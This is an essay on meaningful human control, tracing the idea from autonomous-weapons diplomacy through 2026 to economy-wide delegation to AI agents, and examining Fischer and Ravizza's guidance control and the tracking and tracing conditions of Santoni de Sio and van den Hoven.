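# Meaningful Human Control and Economy-Wide Delegation to AI

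## Where the question comes from

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging automated systems. A system meets it when the people who build or use it keep enough control to remain responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once somebody has launched them. Philosophers have since extended the standard to self-driving cars and other machines that act on people's behalf.

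Across an economy, thousands of firms can hand decisions to AI systems, each for its own reasons, and produce a combined result that none of them chose. Some people think humanity could lose control of its affairs this way. Meaningful human control is a standard from arms control, and whether it can help settle this question depends largely on what campaigners originally wanted from it.

### A phrase for the arms talks

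*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British campaign group that works to limit the harm weapons do. The phrase was a response to confusion in British policy. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence published a note on unmanned aircraft that described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports back to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensor data, and that this could be legal if the software applied the rules of war properly. Then in March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control.

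Article 36's *Killer Robots* argued that these two positions fit badly together, and that requiring only "human control" rules out almost nothing, since some human always sets some parameters of a mission. It therefore asked the government to commit to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, and set out three requirements for it. The operator must have information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, and the likely effects. The operator must also take a positive action to start the attack. Finally, those who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

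The group raised the question with diplomats that November, at a meeting on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty under which states restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Article 36's memo, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), contains the example that people still repeat. A person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, and knows nothing else, is part of the process but controls nothing that matters.

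The memo's other example is more instructive, because it concerns a weapon that armies already had. A commander fires a sensor-fused shell over a chosen area. The shell's sensors search that area for, say, the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell strikes the first thing that matches. That could be a tractor or a school bus, since their engines are warm too. The commander's control comes from knowing how the sensor works and from the limits on where and for how long the shell can search. If the area is small and the time short, she can find out what else is there and call off the attack if necessary. So a person can keep a fair amount of control while leaving the last choice to a machine, as long as she understands the machine and its surroundings well enough. This matters for delegation to AI because almost nobody who hands a decision to an AI system wants to approve every output.

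People called for meaningful human control of weapons because of ethical objections to autonomous weapons, which *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sorts into three groups.

- Robots of the near future cannot draw the distinctions that the laws of war demand. They would have to tell combatants from civilians and judge whether an attack is necessary and the force proportionate, so handing them military tasks may increase the number of wrongs and crimes.
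- It is wrong in principle to let a machine control the life and death of a human being, however good the machine. The Holy See has taken this view.
- After a war crime or a fatal accident, it may be difficult or impossible to hold anyone morally and legally responsible. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap.

Better software could resolve the worry about the laws of war, though no software could resolve the objection of principle. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence expected that software able to handle those laws would probably exist in less than fifteen years. The responsibility gap depends less on the machine's abilities than on how people organise the work around it.

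Requiring human control over each attack was meant to address legal, moral and accountability concerns together. Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36 (2016), argued that machines run a process rather than apply the law, and that a human commander judges in advance whether running it would be lawful. The relevant treaty rules address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. If a person has to make that judgment for every attack, then someone is legally bound by the rules, a human makes the decision to kill, and investigators know whom to question first when something goes wrong.

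### Why states liked it and nobody defined it

Many states welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control" as a basis for discussion at the 2014 expert meeting in Geneva, though some wanted further study. According to UNIDIR, the phrase appealed to governments because they could use it without technical expertise, it fitted the existing law of war, and it did not require diplomats to predict how robotics would develop.

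Another, less flattering reason for the phrase's appeal, which UNIDIR half acknowledged, was that people who disagreed could all endorse it. Some took control to mean that a human operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision. Others held that careful design and reliable performance provide enough control without a human in the loop for each strike. UNIDIR also found that speakers had stopped specifying what was to be controlled. Article 36 had always specified control over individual attacks, but others applied the phrase to weapon systems in general or to certain functions of them.

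Moyes defended the vagueness of "meaningful", writing that the word marks a threshold states still have to negotiate, and that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave them with the same work. UNIDIR added that the law of war already prohibits "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. Both points are fair as diplomacy but less reassuring to anyone who wants to apply the standard, because a test with no agreed content can turn out too strict as easily as too lax. UNIDIR reported the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum requirements proposed at the 2014 meeting.

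Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what "meaningful human control" meant, and so could not derive regulations or design rules from the phrase. To fill this gap, they proposed a theory with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. The second, tracing, requires that its behaviour lead back to at least one person who understands it and can answer for it.

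### Where the weapons talks stand

Meanwhile, diplomats continued to negotiate the wording. By early 2026, the working draft of the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons included the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, an Indian outlet. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. In it, the group describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment.

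According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text, and the group's final version lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. By contrast, the list Moyes drew up in 2016 began with predictable, reliable and transparent technology. States kept the requirement of control but deleted much of what people could have used to judge whether a given weapon met it.

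Delegates discussed the report the following week at a preparatory meeting. According to the United Nations' automatic, unofficial transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate agreed that human control is important and said that each state should decide on its forms and methods. The Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that national interpretations would multiply without clear law.

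The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. States agreed on a looser mandate. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 it is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take. That could still be a binding treaty or a document with no legal force.

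Even accounts of the result differ. *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that 128 countries agreed to open formal negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke more cautiously of a mandate "to elaborate within two years", according to A News. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the weapons convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can hold up the rest. ABC Color named Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents.

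### From one weapon to many firms

Suppose a company that makes cardboard boxes lets an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal through many steps without a person approving each one) set its prices. A supermarket chain that buys the boxes uses another agent for purchasing, and the haulage firm that delivers them uses a third to decide how many drivers to hire. One morning the price of paper rises. By the afternoon the box maker's agent has raised its prices, the supermarket's agent has moved half its order to a supplier abroad, and the haulage firm's agent, forecasting fewer loads, has withdrawn six job adverts. Each manager could read the log that evening and find that the agent did what the firm wanted, though no manager decided that the town should have fewer driving jobs.

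This is a small example of economy-wide delegation, in which many separate parties each hand decisions to AI systems and no party decides the total. The definition requires both conditions. A government that gave one AI system the job of planning its whole economy would be delegating on an enormous scale, but a single party would have chosen the arrangement and could answer for it, which makes it more like the commander and the shell. Markets produced results that nobody chose long before software existed, but under economy-wide delegation a machine inside each firm makes the decision that a buyer, a pricing manager or a recruiter used to make. The definition sets no minimum number of firms, although the total only becomes a worry for a whole society when the practice spreads across many industries.

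Researchers who warn of "gradual disempowerment" claim that many separate decisions to delegate work to AI could together cause people to lose their influence over the economy, culture and states, even if no AI system seeks power. The obvious reply is that people chose every step, since a manager signed each contract, thought it an improvement and could have cancelled it.

The weapons debate gives some reason to doubt this reply. The man with the fire button also chooses freely every time the light comes on. Article 36 argued that he lacks meaningful control because he doesn't have the information he would need to judge the attack. If that is right, a long series of free choices does not show that the people who made them controlled the result. The box maker's manager similarly knows a great deal about boxes but nothing about driving jobs. The responsibility gap seems to carry over as well,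 because each firm asked to answer for the lost jobs can truthfully point to a small and sensible decision of its own.

But there are also reasons to think that the standard will not suit economy-wide delegation. Article 36 insisted on control over individual attacks, and Human Rights Watch (2016) likewise asked for it over attacks and "not simply overall operations". Moyes argued that if commanders and lawyers judged only the broad operation, they could approve it on its expected results even though it contained many separate violations. He feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the idea of an attack until human judgment meant nothing. In the economic case the problem is reversed, because every separate decision may pass inspection while people object to the total. Applying the standard to the total would stretch the object of control far beyond anything Moyes was willing to accept,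 and he might reasonably say that this removes the part of the standard that made it work.

Moyes treated control over a weapon as a way of achieving what the commander intends, so an investigator can compare the result with the intention. Nobody intends a particular number of driving jobs in a country the way a commander intends the result of a strike, so it is unclear what the result should be compared with. UNIDIR noted a related difficulty even for single weapons, which is that a system may act predictably and still produce surprising results in a particular environment. Much of a pricing agent's environment consists of other firms' agents.

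Article 36, UNIDIR and Human Rights Watch were writing about weapons, and none of them extended their reasoning to firms. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is a little easier to extend. They meant it to cover civilian systems from the start, and they based their notion of control on a theory from the philosophy of free will about when people are responsible for their own everyday actions, not on the legal idea of an attack.

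## Guidance control and regulative control

A learner is driving a car with dual controls. She wants to turn right, so she turns the wheel and guides the car round the corner. The instructor beside her also wants the car to go right, and if she had shown any inclination to go elsewhere, he would have taken over and turned it right himself. She shows none, so he never touches the controls.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer uses cases like this one to distinguish two kinds of control that people usually conflate. The learner steers the car in the normal way and for her own reasons, which Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, calls guidance control. She lacks regulative control, the power to make the car go anywhere else. In Fischer's shorthand, she controls the car but has no control *over* it. Drivers ordinarily have both kinds of control, so the difference is hard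 to notice without a slightly odd case.

Fischer and Mark Ravizza built this distinction into a theory of moral responsibility, which they set out in full in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). The theory's main claim is that people need guidance control, but not regulative control, to be responsible for what they do. If that is right, being unable to do otherwise is not enough to excuse someone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later based their account of meaningful human control on this theory.

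Fischer's motive comes from the old dispute about free will. If the laws of nature fix every event in advance, perhaps nobody can do anything other than what they actually do. Fischer (2010) holds in *Precis of My Way* that our status as responsible people should not "hang on a thread", and in particular should not depend on whether physicists find that the laws of nature carry probabilities of 99% or 100%. He admits that this is only a reason to want a theory of responsibility that meets this condition, not evidence that the theory is true.

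### The voter and the standby device

John Locke described a man who stays in a room because he wants to, unaware that the door is locked. He stays voluntarily, though he could not have left. But he could still have decided to leave and tried the door, and a critic can say that his responsibility depends on these alternatives. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt removed them by describing a case in which the person could not even have decided otherwise.

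Fischer (1999) gives a case of this kind in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*. Jones is in a voting booth and has not yet decided between Gore and Bush. Unknown to him, Black, a neurosurgeon working with the Democrats, has put a device in his brain. Just before Jones decides, an involuntary pattern in his brain reveals which candidate he is about to choose. If the pattern points to Gore, the device does not intervene. If it points to Bush, the device stimulates Jones's brain so that he chooses Gore and votes for him. Jones thinks the matter over, chooses Gore and votes for him, and the device only monitors him.

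Jones could not have voted for Bush, or even chosen to, yet it is hard to see why he should be any less responsible for his vote than an ordinary voter. Frankfurt's explanation, which Fischer quotes, is that we could remove the circumstances that took away Jones's alternatives without changing what happened or why.

The obvious objection is that Jones does have an alternative, because his brain could have shown the other pattern. Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and concedes that cases of this kind always contain one, but he doubts that it can be what makes Jones responsible. Suppose that Jones had no alternatives at all, and that Fischer's critics are right that he would then not be responsible. Now add the bare possibility that his brain shows a different pattern, after which a machine produces his vote. Jones would not be acting freely in that case, so it would be strange if adding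 the possibility made him responsible when he votes on his own.

Other critics looked for a more robust alternative in the same cases. Michael McKenna, Keith Wyma and Michael Otsuka each argued that someone like Jones could at least have escaped responsibility, because he would not have been responsible for a vote the device caused. Wyma compares him to a boy learning to ride a bicycle while his father runs alongside, ready to catch him. The boy could not have fallen, but he could have wobbled so badly that his father had to steady him. Because he didn't, Wyma thinks the ride was the boy's own. Otsuka (2009) stresses that this requires less than the power to do otherwise, because a person need only have been able to behave blamelessly, even if he could not have refrained from that type of act.

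Fischer replies that Jones would escape blame only by accident, since Jones knows nothing about the device and could not set out to trigger it. This seems fair to me in Jones's case, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that a way out matters whether or not the person knows about it. The dispute depends on judgments about cases, and Fischer more or less accepts this. When critics complained that he had simply decreed which alternatives count, Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, answered that he had offered intuitive considerations, that they were not decisive, and that he didn't expect anyone to find a decisive argument.

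### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person has guidance control of an action when the action comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. By "mechanism" they mean little more than the way the action came about, such as through ordinary deliberation or electronic stimulation of the brain. To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we hold fixed the one that actually operated and ask how it would have responded to different reasons. Jones's ordinary deliberation passes this test because it would have responded to a good enough reason to vote for Bush. What the device would have done is irrelevant, since it played no part in his decision.

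They offer no general rule for telling one mechanism from another and rely on clear cases. Carl Ginet suggested dropping mechanisms and asking instead whether the agent, as he actually was, responded to reasons. Fischer liked the idea but suspected it would raise the same difficulty, because it would need a rule for separating the agent as he was from the agent as he would have been.

It is also hard to say how responsive a mechanism has to be. A strong standard would require the person to recognise and act on every sufficient reason to do otherwise. Weak-willed people and bad people fail this standard, so it would excuse many of those we most want to blame. A weak standard would require only one possible scenario in which the person has a reason to do otherwise and acts on it, so people whose grasp of reasons is bizarre could meet it. Fischer and Ravizza choose a standard in between, which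 demands more of a person's ability to recognise reasons than of her ability to act on them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, state the two requirements as follows.

- **Receptivity** (recognising reasons) must be regular. There must be possible scenarios in which the same mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the person recognises it. These scenarios must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
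- **Reactivity** (acting on reasons) need only be weak. There must be at least one possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and does otherwise for that reason.

Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50. You would have refused to pay $5 million, so you can recognise at least one reason not to buy. But if you would have seen nothing wrong with a price of $6 million, your grasp of reasons would make no sense, and you would not count as receptive. Fischer and Ravizza require much less for reactivity because they think it is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. So on their view, a man who sees that he should stop but carries on is still responsible.

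Many commentators found this hard to accept. Alfred Mele gives the example of Fred, whose fear of open spaces has kept him indoors for ten years, though he would run out if the house caught fire. Because he would react to a fire, he counts as reactive, and the theory implies that he is responsible for staying in. Fischer replied that he could tighten the requirement so that reacting only to extreme reasons would not count, but he did not specify which reasons are extreme.

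Todd and Tognazzini criticise the other half of the definition. Their example is Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony recognises that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot see that yours is. He meets the theory's requirements, since he recognises plenty of reasons and sometimes acts on them, and the theory does not demand perfect regularity. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. Fischer and Ravizza might reply that Tony's blind spot breaks the understandable pattern their theory requires. But then he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he recognises her pain as a reason not to.

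Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs to Fischer and Ravizza's account. The first is to claim that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise them all, but people plainly have blind spots. The second is to limit this claim to reasons of the same type, so that someone who sees why he should keep a promise to Jim must see why he should keep one to Jill. That sounds more plausible, but Tony could be blind to a whole type of reason, such as everything to do with pain. The third, which Todd and Tognazzini favour, is to also require that the mechanism be able to recognise the reason that actually counts against the act.

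This looks right, and accepting it would change the theory little. A person's generally sound judgment is a poor reason to blame them when they could not see the one thing that mattered. Todd and Tognazzini report that Fischer was the first to notice a version of the problem. However, his 2010 list of contested features he could give up included the idea that reactivity is all of a piece and the part of the theory about how people see themselves, but not the requirement on recognising reasons.

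### Taking responsibility

Someone could make a person respond well to reasons by secretly stimulating her brain, hypnotising her or brainwashing her. Fischer and Ravizza therefore also require that the mechanism be her own. She makes it her own by "taking responsibility" for it, which means coming to hold certain beliefs about herself, typically through a moral upbringing. She must see herself as the source of her behaviour, in that her choices and actions affect the world. She must accept that she is a fair target for reactions such as resentment and gratitude because of how she acts. And she must base both beliefs appropriately on the evidence. Fischer writes that "one acquires control by taking control". As Ovenden (2018) summarises the view in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, she takes responsibility for a kind of process and the behaviour that comes from it, so she does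 not have to endorse each act separately.

In his *Critical Notice of Responsibility and Control* (2002), Paul Russell found neither the arguments for ownership nor those for reasons-responsiveness persuasive. An obvious worry about ownership is that people could escape responsibility by declining to take it. Fischer's 2006 paper replies to other critics, including Mele, who presses this worry with a character called Phil. Influenced by the philosopher Ted Honderich, Phil no longer believes that he is a fair target for anyone's resentment. He is otherwise a normal responsible adult, yet on the theory he is not responsible for anything he does in this state of mind.

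Fischer was not sure what to say about Phil, but he was willing to drop the requirement that people see themselves as fair targets. He would still require that they see themselves as the source of their actions and that this view rest on evidence. He admitted that what remained would no longer match the ordinary idea of taking responsibility.

The concession handles Phil's case but not every case like it. A sailor who knows that his rudder is broken is right not to see himself as steering, and the theory rightly excuses him. But a manager who has handed pricing to software may wrongly come to believe that the prices are no longer his doing. He also fails the source requirement, and Fischer's revised version still seems to excuse him because of a convenient mistake.

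### From acts to consequences

People usually care less about an act than about its consequences. Fischer and Ravizza (1998) use the example of the *Exxon Valdez* in *Responsibility for Consequences*, a chapter of their book. The captain was presumably responsible for how he steered the tanker, but everyone wanted to settle responsibility for the oil slick.

Fischer and Ravizza extend guidance control to consequences by adding a second stage. The act must come from a reasons-responsive mechanism, and the outcome must also be sensitive to the act. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, give an exact version. Suppose that a person does A through a type of mechanism M, and that A causes an outcome C through a type of process P. The sequence leading to C is responsive if and only if there is some other act, A\*, that meets both of these conditions:

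- There is a possible scenario in which a mechanism of type M operates, the person has reason to do A\*, and the person does A\*.
- If the person did A\*, and a process of type P took place, and no triggering event occurred that did not actually occur, then C would not occur.

A triggering event is any event that would start a chain of causes leading to C, whether another person's act or a natural event such as lightning striking a house. Under the definition, we ignore backup causes that never operated. In 1992 Fischer and Ravizza paired the definition with the weak standard of reasons-responsiveness. Fischer's 1997 paper keeps the structure but requires the moderate standard, and he calls the definition an approximation.

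In their main example, Sam decides to kill the mayor because he dislikes the mayor's progressive taxes. His friend Jack approves but worries that Sam will waver, so he secretly puts a device in Sam's brain that will make him go through with it if he hesitates. Sam shoots the mayor without hesitating, but the mayor would have been shot whatever Sam decided. Sam's ordinary deliberation could have led him to lower the gun (A\*) instead of pulling the trigger (A) if he had seen good reason to. Jack's device never activated, so we set it aside, and without it the mayor survives when Sam lowers the gun. Sam therefore had guidance control of the mayor's being shot, and he is responsible for it even though he could not have prevented it.

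In a contrasting case, Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan, who had nothing to do with the launch, can deflect it to a less crowded part of the city but not away from the city, and she deflects it. Joan is responsible for where in Washington the missile lands, but surely not for the fact that Washington is bombed. The definition gives the same answer, because the missile hits Washington whatever Joan does, and we cannot set it aside as an unused backup when it is already in the air. The outcome was inevitable for the person concerned in both cases, so inevitability cannot be what excuses Joan. The difference is that the missile actually caused the bombing, while Jack's device was never triggered.

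Outcomes caused by several people are harder. Charlie and Betty, who don't know about each other, shoot the president at the same instant, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Each could say that the president would have died anyway, and if we accepted both excuses nobody would be responsible. Fischer and Ravizza "bracket" the other bullet when judging each assassin. This goes beyond ignoring causes that never came into play, because the other assassin really did fire. They call the issues in joint responsibility complex and don't pursue them. Each shot was also sufficient by itself, which is rarely true of one firm's contribution to something like a national price level.

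Guidance control of a consequence can also be fairly minimal. The man with the fire button in Article 36's example seems to have it. He would stop pressing if somebody showed him a school bus on the screen, and if he did not press there would be no attack. But he lacks knowledge, which Fischer and Ravizza treat as a separate condition of responsibility and mostly leave aside. So a person can have guidance control of an attack without having what the campaigners meant by meaningful control.

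Ginet rejects the verdict on Sam. He believes people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, so he holds Sam responsible for his bullet hitting the mayor but not for the mayor's death. He adds that Sam is just as wicked either way. Fischer finds it odd to hold someone responsible for the fact that a death resulted from his act but not for the death itself, though he grants that the two views may not differ in practice.

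Ginet's other objection is more serious, because it concerns which causes we may set aside. John sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. He doesn't know that sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer and Ravizza say John is responsible for not trying, but not for the child's not being saved. In another version the sharks are in a pen, and a man who wants the child to drown will release them if John jumps in. Here they say John is responsible for the child's not being saved, since nobody actually released the sharks. Ginet thinks John has the same amount of control in both cases.

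In his reply, Fischer leaves the notion of a triggering event for future work and appeals to consistency. He argues that if we ignore an intervener who is waiting to act on someone's brain, we should also ignore one who is waiting on the beach. That will persuade people who accept the Frankfurt cases, but it doesn't give them a way to distinguish causes already at work from causes on standby in cases less clear than sharks in a pen with a gate. A firm that says a rival would have done the same thing anyway could be describing either kind of cause.

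## Tracking and tracing for a single system

Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about mechanisms inside one person's mind. To apply their theory to machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow an idea from philosophy of mind, that people also think and decide by means of things outside their heads. If a notebook can be part of how someone remembers, an autonomous machine can be part of how someone acts. Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements can then be applied to the whole mechanism, including the machine. The requirement that it respond to reasons becomes tracking, and the requirement that it be the person's own becomes tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call both conditions necessary for meaningful human control.

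They take no side in the wider dispute about free will, but Fischer and Ravizza's theory suits them because it doesn't make responsibility depend on a special human power to escape the causes acting on us. Machines have no such power, so if responsibility depended on it, handing a decision to a machine might by itself leave no one responsible for it.

### Responding to the right things

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final, and Federer is about to win. While you make coffee, rain stops play, and the BBC fills the gap with last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. You come back, see Federer serving for the match in the replay, and switch off, sure that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and he wins. You had good grounds for your belief and it turned out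 to be true, but you did not know it.

Nozick's explanation is that you would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. He holds that you know something only if, besides believing it and being right, you meet two conditions about how things might have gone:

- If it were not true, you would not believe it.
- If it were true, you would believe it, and not only in the exact circumstances that happened to arise.

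Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same conditionals to machines. Suppose an officer relies on a system to find out whether there are children near a target. The system should report children if there were any, and report none if there were none. A system that gives the right answer by luck fails this test. The test does not require perfection, so probabilistic machine-learning systems can pass it, but people have to decide how much reliability is enough for a particular purpose.

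Their clearest example is a classifier that learns to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gets every new picture right, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf. To track wolves, it would have to identify correctly whether an animal was a wolf across a great variety of settings. A long record of correct answers would not reveal the fault if the new pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures.

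Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, illustrate tracking with a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature and stays still when only the humidity changes. They also describe someone who accepts a new job whenever the salary is higher. That person tracks money and may not care whether the work is rewarding.

Tracking requires a machine to respond to people's moral reasons as well as detect the facts. If the figures near the target are young men carrying explosives rather than children, the officer could lawfully attack them, so her reasons change and the system's behaviour should change too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require a decision-making system to demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between the person and the effects. They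 compare a system that fails this test, even an efficient one, to a person acting under a phobia or a powerful drug. In both cases, a human mind causes the behaviour but does not control it in the way that makes people responsible.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons the system must track, except that they must be human. A system can meet it without constantly following its operator, as long as it responds sufficiently to the relevant reasons of someone else along the chain, such as a designer, programmer or legislator. A self-driving car, for example, should obey all the traffic rules that the public authority sets and some of the unwritten customs of the road, but possibly not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. Engineers and planners can also improve tracking by changing a machine's surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under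 meaningful human control on roads without cyclists.

The drawback of this flexibility is that somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant before anyone can establish whether a system tracks them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who accept the condition may still disagree about whether a given system meets it. A delivery robot, for example, might get parcels to customers on time by crowding pedestrians off the pavement, responding to the company's reasons but ignoring the town council's. Engineers could confirm this and still not know whether the robot was under meaningful human control, because that depends on whose reasons should govern how it uses the pavement.

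### Understanding the machine and answering for it

A drunk driver who hits someone may be too drunk at that moment to respond to reasons. We hold him responsible anyway, because he chose to drink while knowing he would drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace his responsibility for the crash back to that earlier choice. Sometimes they trace responsibility to a different person, for instance if someone had slipped a drug into the driver's tea.

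Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases with several people and an intelligent machine between them. Their example is the collision avoidance system in a modern aircraft, which swerves when another plane comes dangerously close. Pilots normally defer to it in an emergency, although they can override it. A pilot ought to check beforehand, or have others check for him, that the system will allow him to do what he should. If he neglects this and later cannot correct a manoeuvre, his responsibility for the collision traces back to the missed check. No pilot can inspect everything, so he has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If he did his part and one of them did not, responsibility may trace to that person instead. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

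The tracing condition requires at least one human being, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets both of these requirements:

- (a) She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
- (b) She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her because of how the system affects the world and the role she occupies.

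Part (b) is based on Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that people see themselves as fair targets of reactions such as blame, but it is looser because it requires only that they be "in a position to understand" this. The manager who wrongly thinks that his software's prices are no longer his doing is still in a position to understand that customers may blame him, so he meets the requirement as written and his mistake does not excuse him.

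Elsewhere, though, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven lean towards a stricter view. They write that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if its commanders do not feel that its actions are their own, however strict their legal duties. This view fits their aims better than the looser wording, because they want tracing to ensure that there are people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent an accident, as well as to identify someone to blame after one. Someone who could have understood the risk but never did is unlikely to prevent an accident.

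Part (a) can be demanding too. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone. The list includes the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the list against the legal scholar Roorda, who suggested that commanders keep enough control if they follow existing procedures, such as NATO's for choosing targets. They agree with Roorda that a controller can be far from the attack in space and time, but they don't think we can assume that a commander understands everything on Saxon's list just because a procedure requires her to.

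### A deliberate crime and an honest mistake

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven test the conditions on two cases. In one, a commander uses an autonomous weapon in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, knowing that the weapon cannot comply with the laws of war. They judge that the weapon meets both conditions, so a war crime can be committed under meaningful human control. Tracing holds because the commander understands the weapon and is clearly culpable. They argue that tracking also holds because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are wrong, and to the features of the battlefield that she wants it to respond to.

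In the other case nobody intends harm. The programmers know exactly what the weapon cannot do, but they assume that commanders will decide responsibly when to use it, so they do not feel responsible for its use. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs, but they have too little training or experience to see the weapon's limits, and they expect too much of it. Each group meets only one part of the tracing condition, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control and there is a responsibility gap.

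There is good reason to require both knowledge and concern of the same person, even if the programmers and commanders together knew enough and cared enough. A programmer who knows about a flaw but considers it someone else's business has little reason to warn anyone, so a commander who would have acted on the warning never receives it. Better training would give the commanders the knowledge they lack, which could close this particular gap.

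The judgment that the criminal commander's weapon passes is less secure. Tracking is supposed to concern the moral reasons *relevant* in the circumstances, and the most relevant ones in her case are presumably those she is ignoring. Whether the weapon passes depends on what "reasons" means, which later writers had to explain further.

### Near and remote reasons

A car's right turn may have several good explanations. As Veluwenkamp (2022) recounts, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a driver who intends to leave the motorway, but also to get home, have an early night, and do well at work. They arrange such reasons on a scale of proximity. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to steer right, are usually simple and close in time to what the car does. Distal reasons, such as plans, values and norms, are more complex and further away. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't define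 the scale exactly, so we can use it to judge which of two reasons is more distal, but not by how much.

Different people tend to supply reasons at different points on this scale. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) gives the example of a driver, whose reasons for controlling the vehicle are proximal, and society, whose values and norms are distal.

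The distinction between proximal and distal reasons explains how a machine can respond to its driver's every action and still not serve him. In 2016 a driver died after his car, in autonomous mode, misidentified a large white truck as sky. Such a car may respond well to proximal reasons, since it slows when the driver brakes. But he presumably also intended to arrive alive, and the car could not act on that intention once it had misidentified the truck and he had failed to brake in time. So more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful control. A car that detected an inattentive driver and pulled over by itself would track his distal reasons better than one that slowed only when he braked.

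### Reasons that count and reasons that move people

Veluwenkamp asks what kind of thing a system should track at any point on the scale. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. Her *motivating* reason is this belief and desire, which are mental states. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. If it isn't going to rain, Alida has a motivating reason to carry the umbrella but no normative one.

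Veluwenkamp found that other researchers had read the tracking condition as being about motivating reasons, or something close to them. Some defined reasons as whatever can motivate and explain behaviour, such as intentions and plans. He argues that this cannot be right, because the condition gets much of its appeal from theories of individual responsibility, and those theories need normative reasons. A drug addict with an irresistible craving still acts on motivating reasons, because she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one. Her control is impaired because she cannot act on the facts that count against taking it, for example that her life would be better if she stopped. A system that faithfully followed its user's reasoning, errors included, would have a similar defect.

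If Veluwenkamp is right, the criminal commander's weapon seems to fail the tracking condition, because the presence of civilians counts against the attack whether or not she cares, and the weapon doesn't respond to it. Yet she is obviously responsible, which is awkward for a standard that is supposed to describe the control responsibility requires. We could rescue the original verdict by counting her as part of the system. The weapon can't respond to the reasons against the attack, but she can recognise them, and she would presumably act on some of them if, for example, her own family lived in the town. Fischer and Ravizza require little more than this of someone who knowingly does wrong. So whether the system tracks the right reasons may depend on what we count as part of it.

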